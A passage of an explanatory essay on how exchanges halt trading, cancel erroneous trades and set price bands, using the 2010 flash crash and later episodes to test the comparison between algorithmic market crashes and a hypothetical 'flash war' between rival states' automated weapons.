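# Trading Halts, Cancelled Trades and Clearinghouses: What Protects Automated Markets and Is Missing Between Rival States

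## Why are trading algorithms compared with rival states, and what is the objection?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that comes largely from automated trading and mostly reverses soon after. The best-known example hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Writers on military AI cite it as a warning. If rival firms' trading programs can push one another into a collapse nobody intended, they argue, rival states' automated weapons might push one another into a war. They call that hypothetical event a flash war, an escalation between automated military systems that is too fast for people to stop.

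Markets, however, have backstops, which are arrangements outside the competing parties that stop, absorb or reverse damage once their interaction has gone wrong. Exchanges halt trading, officials cancel trades, and clearinghouses cover the debts of traders who cannot pay. Rival states have no authority above them to do these jobs. The warning from markets may still apply to states, depending on what the backstops do and how trading programs get into trouble.

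### How trading programs set each other off

An exchange runs a marketplace for shares and other financial contracts. Traders send it orders, such as "buy 100 shares at $20 or less", and its computers match buyers with sellers to make trades. Because the matching happens on its computers, the exchange can also refuse orders or stop matching them, which no single trader can do.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), a paper on how to approve autonomous machines for use, describes a trading algorithm as a system that submits buy and sell orders according to some trading strategy. The owner chooses the strategy in advance, and the program carries it out by itself. Firms use these programs mainly for speed. People cannot watch a market and react to it in microseconds, as Paul Scharre points out in his 2018 book *Army of None*, so a firm that wants to compete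 at that pace has to delegate.

Many of the fastest programs belong to market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same share throughout the day, say at $10.00 and $10.01, and earn the difference. Other traders depend on them because otherwise a seller would have to find somebody who wants to buy at the same moment. But market makers don't want to keep the shares. Knight Capital, one of the largest, carried out 17 percent of all trades on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ, according to *Army of None*, and sold what it bought within the day, sometimes within fractions of a second. When prices fall faster than such a firm can resell, it has good reason to dump its shares, lower its offers or stop buying, and any of these makes the fall worse for everybody else.

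A simple case of programs amplifying each other occurred on Amazon. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. He worked out their pricing rules, which *Army of None* retells. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because it did not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) every day. At that rate, a book that starts at $134.97, the price to which it later returned, takes about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93.

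Prices rise if the product of the two numbers is above one and fall if it is below one. If the second seller had matched its rival's price instead of adding a margin, the product would have been 0.9983 and both prices would have slowly fallen. Neither seller could tell from its own rule alone which way prices would move, because that depends on both rules.

Financial markets contain far more than two programs, and the danger is usually falling prices, but the feedback loop works the same way. A program sells because the price has fallen, its sale lowers the price further, and the lower price prompts another program to sell. The effect grows when the programs resemble one another. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a modelling paper on what happens when traders adopt similar algorithms, estimated the size of this effect in the 2010 crash. Its index of similarity in the algorithms' behaviour rose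 from about 0.45 in calm trading to about 0.85 during the fall. An underlying shock of 3.5 percent became an observed drop of 5.7 percent, so the model attributes about 39 percent of the drop to amplification. That estimate depends on the 3.5 percent figure, which comes from the model and cannot be observed directly. The rise in similarity under stress is perhaps the more interesting result, because it suggests that programs' behaviour in a calm market may be a poor guide to their behaviour in a crash.

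*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* considers adding a layer of software that would reason about unusual situations and, for instance, suspend a trading program's normal strategy in a crash. It concludes that such a layer is unlikely in practice because trading is so fast. If so, markets need a safeguard that doesn't rely on the program to recognise that something has gone wrong.

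### From flash crash to flash war

The comparison between automated markets and weapons goes back at least to April 2015. In Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited both the bookshop and the 2010 crash and warned that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". In his example of a cyber conflict, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and automatically attack A's systems, and A's defences respond in kind. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset thresholds that widen the retaliation to new networks.

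Velez-Green also saw that alerting the humans might not help. If officials in B realised what was happening, they could reduce the tension by switching off their counter-attacks, but this would leave B exposed unless A did the same. Both countries would gain if both stopped, but neither can safely stop first. He attributed this to the lack of trust or of any mechanism to enforce a mutual stand-down. In a market, the exchange provides that mechanism by halting trading for everyone at once.

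Later writers have often echoed Scharre's version of the comparison. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), which he published in February 2016 while at CNAS, treats the 2010 crash as an example of what happens when autonomous systems compete at speeds beyond human reaction. Competitors keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test in advance how they will interact, and competitors can exploit an algorithm they can predict. Both points apply to armies at least as well as to trading firms. But Scharre noted in the same passage that stock markets have outside regulators who can enforce stabilising measures, while in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He concluded that militaries would have to build their own fail-safes.

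Scharre has repeated this caveat ever since. In *Army of None* (2018), a Carnegie Council talk that shares its title with his book, he said that war has no referee and no regulator to press a pause button. That September, in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he wrote that regulators had managed flash crashes by installing circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, and that battlefields lack them. He made the same argument in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. He described trading too fast for people, flash crashes and circuit breakers, then said there was "no good way to do that in warfare".

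By late 2018 the idea had reached serving officers. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), writing in the US National Defense University's journal *PRISM*, opened with an imagined nuclear exchange between the United States and China whose cause nobody can afterwards establish. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) described nations automating their defences, after which an error in one system sets off a spiral of attack and counter-attack too quick for people to interrupt. As a second difference from markets, they observed that the market recovered quickly in 2010, whereas the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states more bluntly that market crashes affect only money.

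Some people who find the comparison useful doubt that a flash war between physical weapons is likely. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for the problem of machines with unexpected side effects, and he too remarked that the military has no time-out. But he was not worried about a flash war, except in electronic warfare and cyberspace. Even a hypersonic weapon, he said in *Army of None*, would take 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, not 20 milliseconds. Scharre largely agreed in his talk, calling flash wars between physical machines "probably not that plausible" because physics slows them to a pace at which people could begin to react. In cyberspace, he said, whole exchanges could pass in milliseconds. The comparison is therefore strongest for software that fights software, and much weaker for ships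 and missiles.

Slower accidents are also possible, and are easy to confuse with those in which machines act too fast for people to keep up. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relayed a CNN report that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". But people received the chatbot's answer and prepared to act on it, so the problem was bad information rather than the speed of two machines reacting to each other.

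### The objection

Nearly all these writers say that rival states have no arbiter, and they treat this as a reason for more worry, since the same trigger could start an escalation that nobody could stop. It is also a reason to doubt the evidence, because the market record shows how automated rivals affect one another when backstops exist, and that may reveal little about rivals who have none.

The closest scholarly statement of the problem is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer. They imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other in a crisis, where a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off an exchange of fire. They cite the bookshop and the 2010 crash as proof that runaway interactions between algorithms happen in practice, but add that fail-safes can work on a stock exchange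 because an overarching authority enforces a shared set of rules, "unlike in international politics". Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the lack of an authority that can enforce rules on states, rather than disorder. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton make the same point from an engineering perspective. They argue that central control is essential to a circuit breaker, since the exchange trips it rather than the traders, and that combat has no such centre. They go on to propose a substitute that would rest on treaties.

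The objection seems to weaken only part of the comparison. Market evidence strongly supports the claim that rival programs can start a spiral nobody wanted, whatever halted the spiral afterwards. Greg Berman, an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Scharre much the same about circuit breakers, which he said do not prevent the initial problem but keep its consequences from becoming catastrophic. The evidence is a poor guide to how far a spiral between states would run and how much damage it would do, because the market record reflects both the rivals' behaviour and the effect of the backstops. It is also an imperfect guide to how often such spirals would start, since rivals may behave differently without backstops.

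The frequency of such spirals in markets may be a poor guide to their frequency between rival states, because protection can change how each side behaves. A firm that knows the exchange can halt trading and cancel its worst trades may run riskier programs than it otherwise would, which would make spirals more common in markets than between unprotected rivals. But the lack of protection may push rivals to act early and forcefully, which would make spirals more common between them than in markets. The objection leaves both possibilities open, so it gives no reason to think that states are safe.

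The bookshop case doesn't fully answer the objection either. As far as the accounts show, nobody outside the two sellers stepped in. Someone at one of the companies noticed the price, and it came down. But the programs changed their prices only once a day, which gave people weeks to notice, and Altmann and Sauer point out that no damage followed because nobody bought the book.

### Stopping, absorbing, undoing

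"Backstop" can mean three different protections, and rival states might have one without the others. The first stops the interaction, as when an exchange halts trading. A halt limits further damage but does not undo the damage already done. The second absorbs losses, so that one party's failure does not bring down the parties it owes. A clearinghouse does this by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and covering the loss if one of them defaults. The third reverses the act itself, as when an exchange cancels a trade.

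Reversal, which restores the earlier situation, is easily confused with compensation, which pays for a loss without undoing it. Both differ from a price recovery, which is what people usually mean when they say that a market bounced back.

Suppose an investor has 100 shares worth $40 each. In a flash crash the price drops to $25, her program sells everything for $2,500, and ten minutes later the price is back at $40. She has lost $1,500, and whoever bought from her has gained as much. Under reversal, the exchange cancels the trade, and she gets her shares back and returns the $2,500. Under compensation, the trade stands and her broker pays her $1,500 because its software was at fault, so the buyer keeps the gain and the broker bears the cost. If neither happens, she is still out $1,500, because the recovery only helps investors who kept their shares.

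The quick recovery that Hendrycks and colleagues mention is therefore less reassuring about markets than it sounds, because a price can return to its old level and still leave some people with large losses. It also obscures a difference between trading and fighting, which is that trading losses can sometimes be returned. The investor's $1,500 still exists in somebody else's account and an official can order it back, whereas nobody has a sunk ship to give back.

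## How does an exchange stop a runaway interaction?

An order becomes a trade only in the exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers. If the exchange stops the engine, trading programs can keep sending orders, but no trades will result. The exchange can do this without the trading firms' consent and without knowing which program started the runaway interaction.

Sellers in a crash face a milder version of the dilemma Velez-Green describes in a cyber conflict, because anyone who waits may get a worse price than those who sell at once. A halt makes them all wait, so waiting puts no seller at a disadvantage to the others.

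But an exchange controls only its own engine. Traders can buy and sell the same US share on more than a dozen venues (exchanges and other systems that match orders into trades). If one venue stops, orders can go to the others. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows both an exchange's power to stop trading and the limit of that power. Trading in the main stock index future stopped completely for a few seconds, while trading in individual shares slowed on one exchange and continued everywhere else.

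### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling that day, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so selling it is a quick way to bet or insure against a fall in the whole market. It trades on Globex, the electronic trading system of CME Group, a Chicago exchange company. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, E-Minis made up 78 percent of trading in US stock index futures that day.

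That September, staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published a joint report on the crash. They found that the fund company had used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds just before the low, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same contracts around, but the program checked only volume, so it responded as it would have in a healthy market.

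By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Researchers still dispute how much this order contributed to the crash, and US prosecutors later blamed part of it on a London trader's deceptive orders. For judging the backstop, the shortage of buyers matters more than the cause of the crash.

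Terrence Duffy, CME's executive chairman, described the final second to a congressional committee five days later, in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Several sellers took the E-Mini from just under 1,070 points down to 1,062. That price triggered a stop order for 150 contracts (a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level). The sale moved the price to 1,058.25, which triggered a second stop order for another 150 contracts, and the price dropped to 1,056. The two orders totaled 300 contracts and moved the price by six points, on a day when traders exchanged 5.7 million contracts.

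CME had a safeguard against this kind of cascade, called Stop Price Logic. If a falling price triggers stop orders that would move the E-Mini by more than six points, the engine stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but they cannot enter new market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. The pause began at 2:45:28, and matching resumed at 2:45:33 at a price of 1,056.75. Over the next three minutes, the E-Mini climbed more than 40 points.

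Individual shares did not recover with the futures. CME Group later traced Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, and all three kept falling after the futures had reached their low. The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, a slow mode that gives buyers time to arrive. It slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, in Accenture at 2:46:10 and in 3M at 2:50:36. But no other exchange had a slow mode, so orders moved to venues with fewer buyers and the prices fell further. Accenture, which had traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent. The rules required market makers to offer something, so some kept placeholder offers at such prices and never expected anyone to accept them.

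Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that the regulators at first suspected the New York exchange's slow mode had made matters worse. Their September report put more weight on the many firms that had withdrawn their offers or switched off their programs. In either case, slowing trading on one venue could not stabilize a price that other venues were also setting.

The market as a whole also had a circuit breaker, but it was not triggered. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by just under 10 percent. Duffy explained that a 10 percent fall could have halted trading earlier in the day, but by then only a 20 percent fall would have. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

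### How much did the five seconds achieve?

Duffy told Congress that the pause had helped the recovery, and recommended that other markets adopt it. He had an interest in saying so, since his company ran the market in which the crash gathered speed, and he had argued in the same testimony against restricting high-speed traders, who were important customers. People with less at stake also approved of the pause. The regulators concluded in their September report that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. An official advisory committee later agreed that it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though its members warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

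The best evidence comes from comparing futures with shares. Duffy said the two had fallen almost in step until futures trading paused. Futures then began to rise, while shares, which had not paused, kept falling.

This is not persuasive, because the futures market also had far more buyers and sellers. At the height of the turmoil, by Duffy's own figures, trading in the E-Mini was eight to ten times as large as trading in SPY, the biggest fund that tracks the same index. A market that active might well have recovered first without a pause. SPY trades on the stock exchanges, which had no such pause, yet Duffy noted that it was recovering substantially while individual shares still fell. Traders keep the prices of SPY and the E-Mini close together by buying whichever is cheaper, so the pause in the E-Mini could have helped both recover. Or both could have recovered because buyers wanted the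 whole index at that price.

The order of events also casts doubt on whether the pause stopped the fall. In Duffy's account, "renewed buying from multiple firms" met the sellers at 1,056, and only then did the market enter the pause. All of this took place within about a second, so the order may not mean much. But if buyers had already returned, the pause may have coincided with the bottom without causing it. A safeguard that reacts to very steep falls will often act near the lowest price anyway.

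The pause plausibly helped. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and firms could enter offers to buy without the risk that the next wave of selling would hit them first. A single episode isn't enough to tell how far the price would have fallen without the pause, but this one shows that an exchange can detect a cascade and stop it within about a second, with no person making the decision.

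### The rules in US markets today

The main lesson regulators drew from the individual shares was that a halt has to apply on every venue. In 2012 the SEC approved price bands, which set temporary upper and lower limits on the price at which a stock may trade. The law firm Sidley explains in *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) that the bands depend on the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes, and that their width varies with the type of security, its previous closing price and the time of day.

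For a large company's stock with an average price of $100, the usual band is 5 percent, so it can trade between $95 and $105. If bad news makes sellers willing to accept $90, no venue may carry out a trade at that price. Once the lowest offer to sell reaches $95 and nobody will buy there, the stock enters a "limit state". If buyers accept those offers or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which all other venues must observe, and then reopens trading with an auction that sets one price for everybody.

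The 15 seconds help show whether a program has sold too much at once or the stock is worth less, which can look alike at first. In the first case, other firms will probably notice a bargain at $95 and buy. If nobody wants the stock at that price even after 15 seconds, which is ample time for an algorithm, the price probably has to change.

Because the average moves with the price, the bands catch sudden falls better than steady ones. A stock that loses $1 every minute would drop from $100 to $90 in ten minutes without triggering a pause. Its five-minute average would then be about $92.50, which puts the lower band near $88.

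A separate rule covers deep falls in the whole market. If the S&P 500 drops 7 percent below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges halt for 15 minutes. They halt for another 15 minutes at 13 percent and close for the day at 20 percent. The first two thresholds don't apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close. On 6 May 2010 the index was down about 8.6 percent at its lowest, so the present rule would have stopped trading in all shares near the bottom of the crash.

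These thresholds took several attempts to set. The first market-wide breakers, introduced after the crash of October 1987, were set in points rather than percentages. According to Duffy, a 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12 percent, would trigger the first halt. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds, but too little, and when the breaker first tripped, on 27 October 1997, the Dow had lost only about 4.5 percent. The exchanges then switched to percentages, but set them so high that the market's fall in 2010 did not reach the first threshold.

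Halts act once prices are moving, while other controls check individual orders before they reach the matching engine. CME, for instance, rejects any E-Mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, which protects against typing errors. Since the SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, brokers who trade on an exchange or connect customers to one have had to block orders that look mistaken or would take a customer past a preset credit limit. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, after a faulty program cost the firm more than $460 million in 2012.

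Such checks would have done little on 6 May. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, could afford to, and sent them in small orders that each looked normal. Checks on individual orders can catch a broken program but not several working programs that do damage together, so the market also needs a mechanism that monitors the price.

### Do halts calm a market or hasten the selling?

A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but investors who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price threshold that triggers the halt seems to pull the price towards it.

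Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modeled a version of it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors expect higher returns and borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. The borrowing is tolerable while the market is open because investors can sell gradually as prices fall. An investor who puts in $100 of her own money, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares will lose her entire $100 if the price halves. She can sell long before that in an open market, but not during a halt.

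As the price nears the threshold, the optimists therefore sell shares to pay off their loans. The pessimists have to buy these shares and will do so only at a lower price. The lower price brings the halt closer, so more optimists sell. In the model, even though nobody panics or makes a mistake, the circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the market will reach the threshold.

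The model shows that a halt can do this harm and explains why the harm should grow with the length of the halt. In the model's basic form, the market stays closed until the end of the day. A borrower has much less to fear from a five-second pause, and she could hardly anticipate CME's pause because it depends on stop orders that other traders cannot see. The model also omits the faulty programs and sudden shortages of buyers that halts are meant to address, so we cannot use it to judge whether halts do more harm than good.

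On 4 January 2016, China's exchanges introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The index crossed both thresholds that day, reaching the second only about six minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. On 7 January it crossed both again, this time reaching the second within a minute or two of trading resuming, and shares traded for roughly a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

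This fits the magnet effect well. The second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, so anyone who still held shares when trading resumed had good reason to sell immediately. The US rule leaves six points between its first two thresholds and does not close the market until prices have fallen 20 percent. But Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices would probably have fallen without any breaker, though perhaps not as quickly.

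Something similar happened in the US market in October 1997. After a half-hour halt, the Dow fell to the second threshold in about 25 minutes, and the exchanges closed early. The Dow regained more than half of the loss the next day.

The halts of March 2020 went better. As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent and triggered a 15-minute halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The MWCB Working Group, an industry panel named after the market-wide circuit breaker, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and recommended making the rules permanent without changes. Its members included the exchanges that operate the breaker, so they too were judging their own work. The closing prices are more ambiguous. The index closed below its level at the halt on the first three days, down 7.6, 9.5 and 12 percent, and above it on the fourth, down 5.2 percent. But it never fell 13 percent, which would have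 triggered a second halt. If fear of a second halt had driven the selling, as it seems to have done in China, at least one of the four days would probably have had one.

None of these episodes shows what would have happened without the halt. Exchanges halt trading on their worst days, so simply comparing days with and without halts will always link halts with bad outcomes. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing pauses in single stocks with similar price moves that did not lead to a pause. In such comparisons on NASDAQ, pauses tended to end a stock's run up or down and helped traders settle on a new price, but afterwards prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

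Halts can also interfere with one another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 US stocks and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Market makers normally keep its price in line with the basket, buying the fund when it is cheaper than the shares it holds. That morning they couldn't value the baskets because many of the shares had not opened or were paused. They withdrew, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. When a fund reopened at too low a price, its new bands were set around that price, so a rebound could hit the upper limit and trigger another pause. Each halt followed the rules, but together they removed the information traders needed to correct prices. The exchanges later changed how stocks reopen after a pause.

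### When prices fall for a reason

The South Korean market triggered its safeguards unusually often in 2026. One of them, called a sidecar, is milder than a full halt. For five minutes it suspends only program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. Someone worried about trading algorithms might ask for a measure like this, since it stops the machines and lets people keep trading. By the end of July the exchange had used it 43 times on KOSPI, the main share index, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*. Industry officials told Lee that shares had often kept falling until a full halt.

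The same thing happened on 15 October, when KOSPI opened sharply lower and the exchange suspended program trading within minutes. By 11:20 a.m. the index was down 6.73 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks extend losses as AI, US inflation concerns persist* (2026). At 12:38 p.m. the loss reached 8 percent, and the exchange halted all trading in KOSPI shares for 20 minutes. It had halted KOSDAQ, the smaller and more technology-heavy market, a quarter of an hour earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers on KOSPI* (2026). KOSPI closed down 7.57 percent, close to its level at the halt, according to 윤 (2026), *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'*.

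The fall did stop, but prices did not recover. The halt could do little about that, since investors were selling because of US inflation figures and doubts about whether spending on artificial intelligence would pay off, and neither concern had gone away 20 minutes later. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the exchange halted KOSPI again on 6 November, at least the tenth time that year. By the morning of 23 November the index stood at 4,211, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). That was about 24 percent below its close on 15 October.

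In May 2010, by contrast, most prices recovered within half an hour, because little had changed except that buyers had briefly withdrawn. A pause can help when the interaction between traders is the problem, but it only postpones the new price when traders have changed their minds about what shares are worth. An exchange usually can't tell which is happening, because its circuit breaker reacts to the size and speed of the fall, not its cause.

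The same difficulty came up in Washington in September 2026, when the SEC held a roundtable on the protections stocks would need if they traded around the clock. Clancy (2026) reported in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants thought the proposed price bands could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. For example, if a company with a $100 stock announces a disaster at 2 a.m., buyers may be willing to pay only $70, but a 5 percent band would forbid any trade below $95. During the day, a pause and an auction with thousands of participants would soon establish the new price, but at night too few traders may be awake to hold a meaningful auction. Anyone who buys at $95 in the meantime pays a price that the band has kept artificially high.

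## Who can cancel a trade, and what does cancelling repair?

A halt can't help people who have already sold at a terrible price. An exchange can still cancel some of their trades, because its computers only record a trade when they match a buyer with a seller. The shares and money move later, at settlement, which in the US came three business days after the trade in 2010 and now comes one business day after. Before settlement, cancelling a trade takes little more than deleting an entry or adding an opposite one. The exchange also knows which brokers are responsible for each trade, and everyone who trades there has accepted its rules, which allow it to cancel trades.

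The London Metal Exchange (LME), a large venue for industrial metals, cancelled a morning's nickel trades in March 2022. According to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), the LME emailed its members files listing the entries they had to book to reverse each trade, and reserved the right to cancel the trades itself if they did not comply. The cancellation also bound the hedge fund Elliott Associates, which was not a member, because the LME requires its members to write its rules into their contracts with customers.

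In the US, each exchange cancels trades made on its own system, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers, cancels trades made off the exchanges. The SEC approves the rules they follow but doesn't normally choose which trades to cancel. Those rules allow them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, whose price is too far from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the trouble. British law requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases, and the LME's chief executive made the decision to cancel nickel trades himself.

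### Drawing a line after the crash

On 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Seven in ten of those securities were exchange-traded funds, and more than 7,400 of the trades were made at five cents or less. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled none, probably because its slow mode had kept it from matching orders at the worst prices. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212 million at their 2:40 p.m. prices. Investors traded about $56 billion of shares between 2:40 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the cancellations covered well under one percent of the total.

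The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before the crash. Traders could not have known this figure at the time, because the exchanges chose it afterwards. Their rules set a minimum of 10 percent for an event involving five or more securities and let them choose a higher figure. In ordinary cases they usually chose 10 to 20 percent. BATS, one of the exchanges, later told the SEC that settling on a percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would be cancelled.

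The program of the investor in the earlier example sold 100 shares at $25 when they were worth $40. Her price was 37.5 percent too low, so on 6 May her trade would have stood and she would have lost $1,500. If she had sold at $16, exactly 60 percent too low, she would have got all her shares back. At $16.50 she would have got nothing back and lost $2,350. People who sold at prices at least 60 percent too low therefore came out better than people whose prices were bad but not bad enough to be cancelled. Many trades were in the second group. In exchange-traded funds alone, the CFTC and SEC counted about 8,000 trades at 20 to 60 percent below the 2:40 p.m. price.

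The uncertainty may also have deepened the crash. According to FOW, the regulators found in their final report that firms worried about cancellations when deciding whether to keep trading. A firm that buys during a crash helps to stop it, but has good reason to stay out if the exchange may later cancel its purchases and let its sales stand.

### The buyer who has already sold

Suppose A's program sells B 1,000 shares at $1 each when they are worth $40, and B soon resells them to C at $30. The exchange then cancels the first trade because its price was 97.5 percent below the shares' value, but lets the second stand because its price was only 25 percent below.

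B gets his $1,000 back from A, but he no longer has A's shares and still owes 1,000 shares to C. He has to buy them in the market at $40, which costs $40,000. C pays him $30,000, so he loses $10,000.

| | If both trades stand | If the exchange cancels only the first |
|---|---|---|
| A | loses $39,000 | breaks even |
| B | gains $29,000 | loses $10,000 |
| C | gains $10,000 | gains $10,000 |

The cancellation fully repairs A's loss, but it leaves B worse off than if he had never traded. Cancelling the second trade as well would fix this, unless C had already sold to somebody else. Each resale adds another person who relied on the price, and an exchange that followed the whole chain would have to cancel trades made at reasonable prices.

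Cancelling a trade can also cause losses when nothing has been resold, because a trade is often one half of a pair. A firm might buy $100,000 of an index fund and sell $100,000 of index futures at the same time, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the stock exchange cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the futures sale. It then loses about $10,000 if the index rises 10 percent, and prices tend to rise quickly after a flash crash.

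Four of the nine people and organisations that wrote to the SEC about the rules in 2010 raised this danger. They wanted exchanges to let bad trades stand but correct the price. In the example, B would then pay A $40 a share and still lose $10,000, but he would not have to find 1,000 shares in a market that might by then have reached $45. However, the exchange would be imposing a trade that people never agreed to, as B might not have wanted the shares at $40. The LME considered the same idea for nickel in 2022 and rejected it for this reason.

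### From cancelling trades to preventing them

The first reform set the thresholds in advance. In June 2010 the SEC (2010) announced proposals from the exchanges and FINRA, and its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said clear standards would provide "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken". The SEC (2010) approved the proposals that September as a trial. When an event affected 20 or more securities, the exchanges now had to cancel every trade at least 30 percent away from the reference price. For five to 19 securities, the threshold was 10 percent. The investor who sold at $25 would have got her shares back under the 30 percent rule.

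Fixed thresholds have their own weaknesses. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that a trader could manipulate them. If an event involved just under 20 securities, the trader could cause one more bad trade in another stock, so that the 30 percent threshold applied and more of his trades stood. The exchanges also kept some freedom to choose the reference price in large events, and the new thresholds did not help people like B.

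Other commenters wanted exchanges to prevent bad trades rather than cancel them afterward, as futures markets already tried to do. CME had a "no bust" range for the E-Mini of six points in either direction, within which it would not cancel trades. Its five-second pause used the same limit, which helped prevent trades that CME might otherwise have had to cancel.

Stock exchanges got a similar tool in 2013, when the price bands came into force. For years the bands conflicted with the rules for cancelling trades. A $100 stock could trade at $96, inside a 5 percent band, but that 4 percent difference was enough to make the trade eligible for cancellation. Traders asked the exchanges to remove the conflict.

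The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) approved rules, effective that October, under which a trade inside the price bands during regular hours normally stands. The other US exchanges planned to adopt matching rules. The trial rules for cancellation became permanent, but they now apply mainly before the market opens, after it closes, and to a few securities without bands. During the day, an exchange can still cancel if its own systems fail and let through a trade outside the bands, or if a trade happens after the stock's main exchange has declared a halt. It can also cancel if the bands were wrong, which can happen when a new stock's first trade is at a clearly wrong price and the system sets the bands around it.

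The exchange argued for the change on the grounds that bands protect investors better, because they prevent bad trades. B never receives the cheap shares, so he cannot resell them, and a firm that buys one half of a pair can rely on keeping it. With an average price of $40 and a 5 percent band, the investor's program could not have sold below $38. At that price she would have lost $200 rather than $1,500, though no one would have repaid the $200.

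### Knight Capital

Most of the trades that caused Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 were made at ordinary prices, but there were far too many of them. Knight, a large market maker, sent customers' orders to exchanges through a program called a router. In 2005 it moved a piece of the router's code, which broke an old function that Knight no longer used but had never removed. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders then triggered the broken function.

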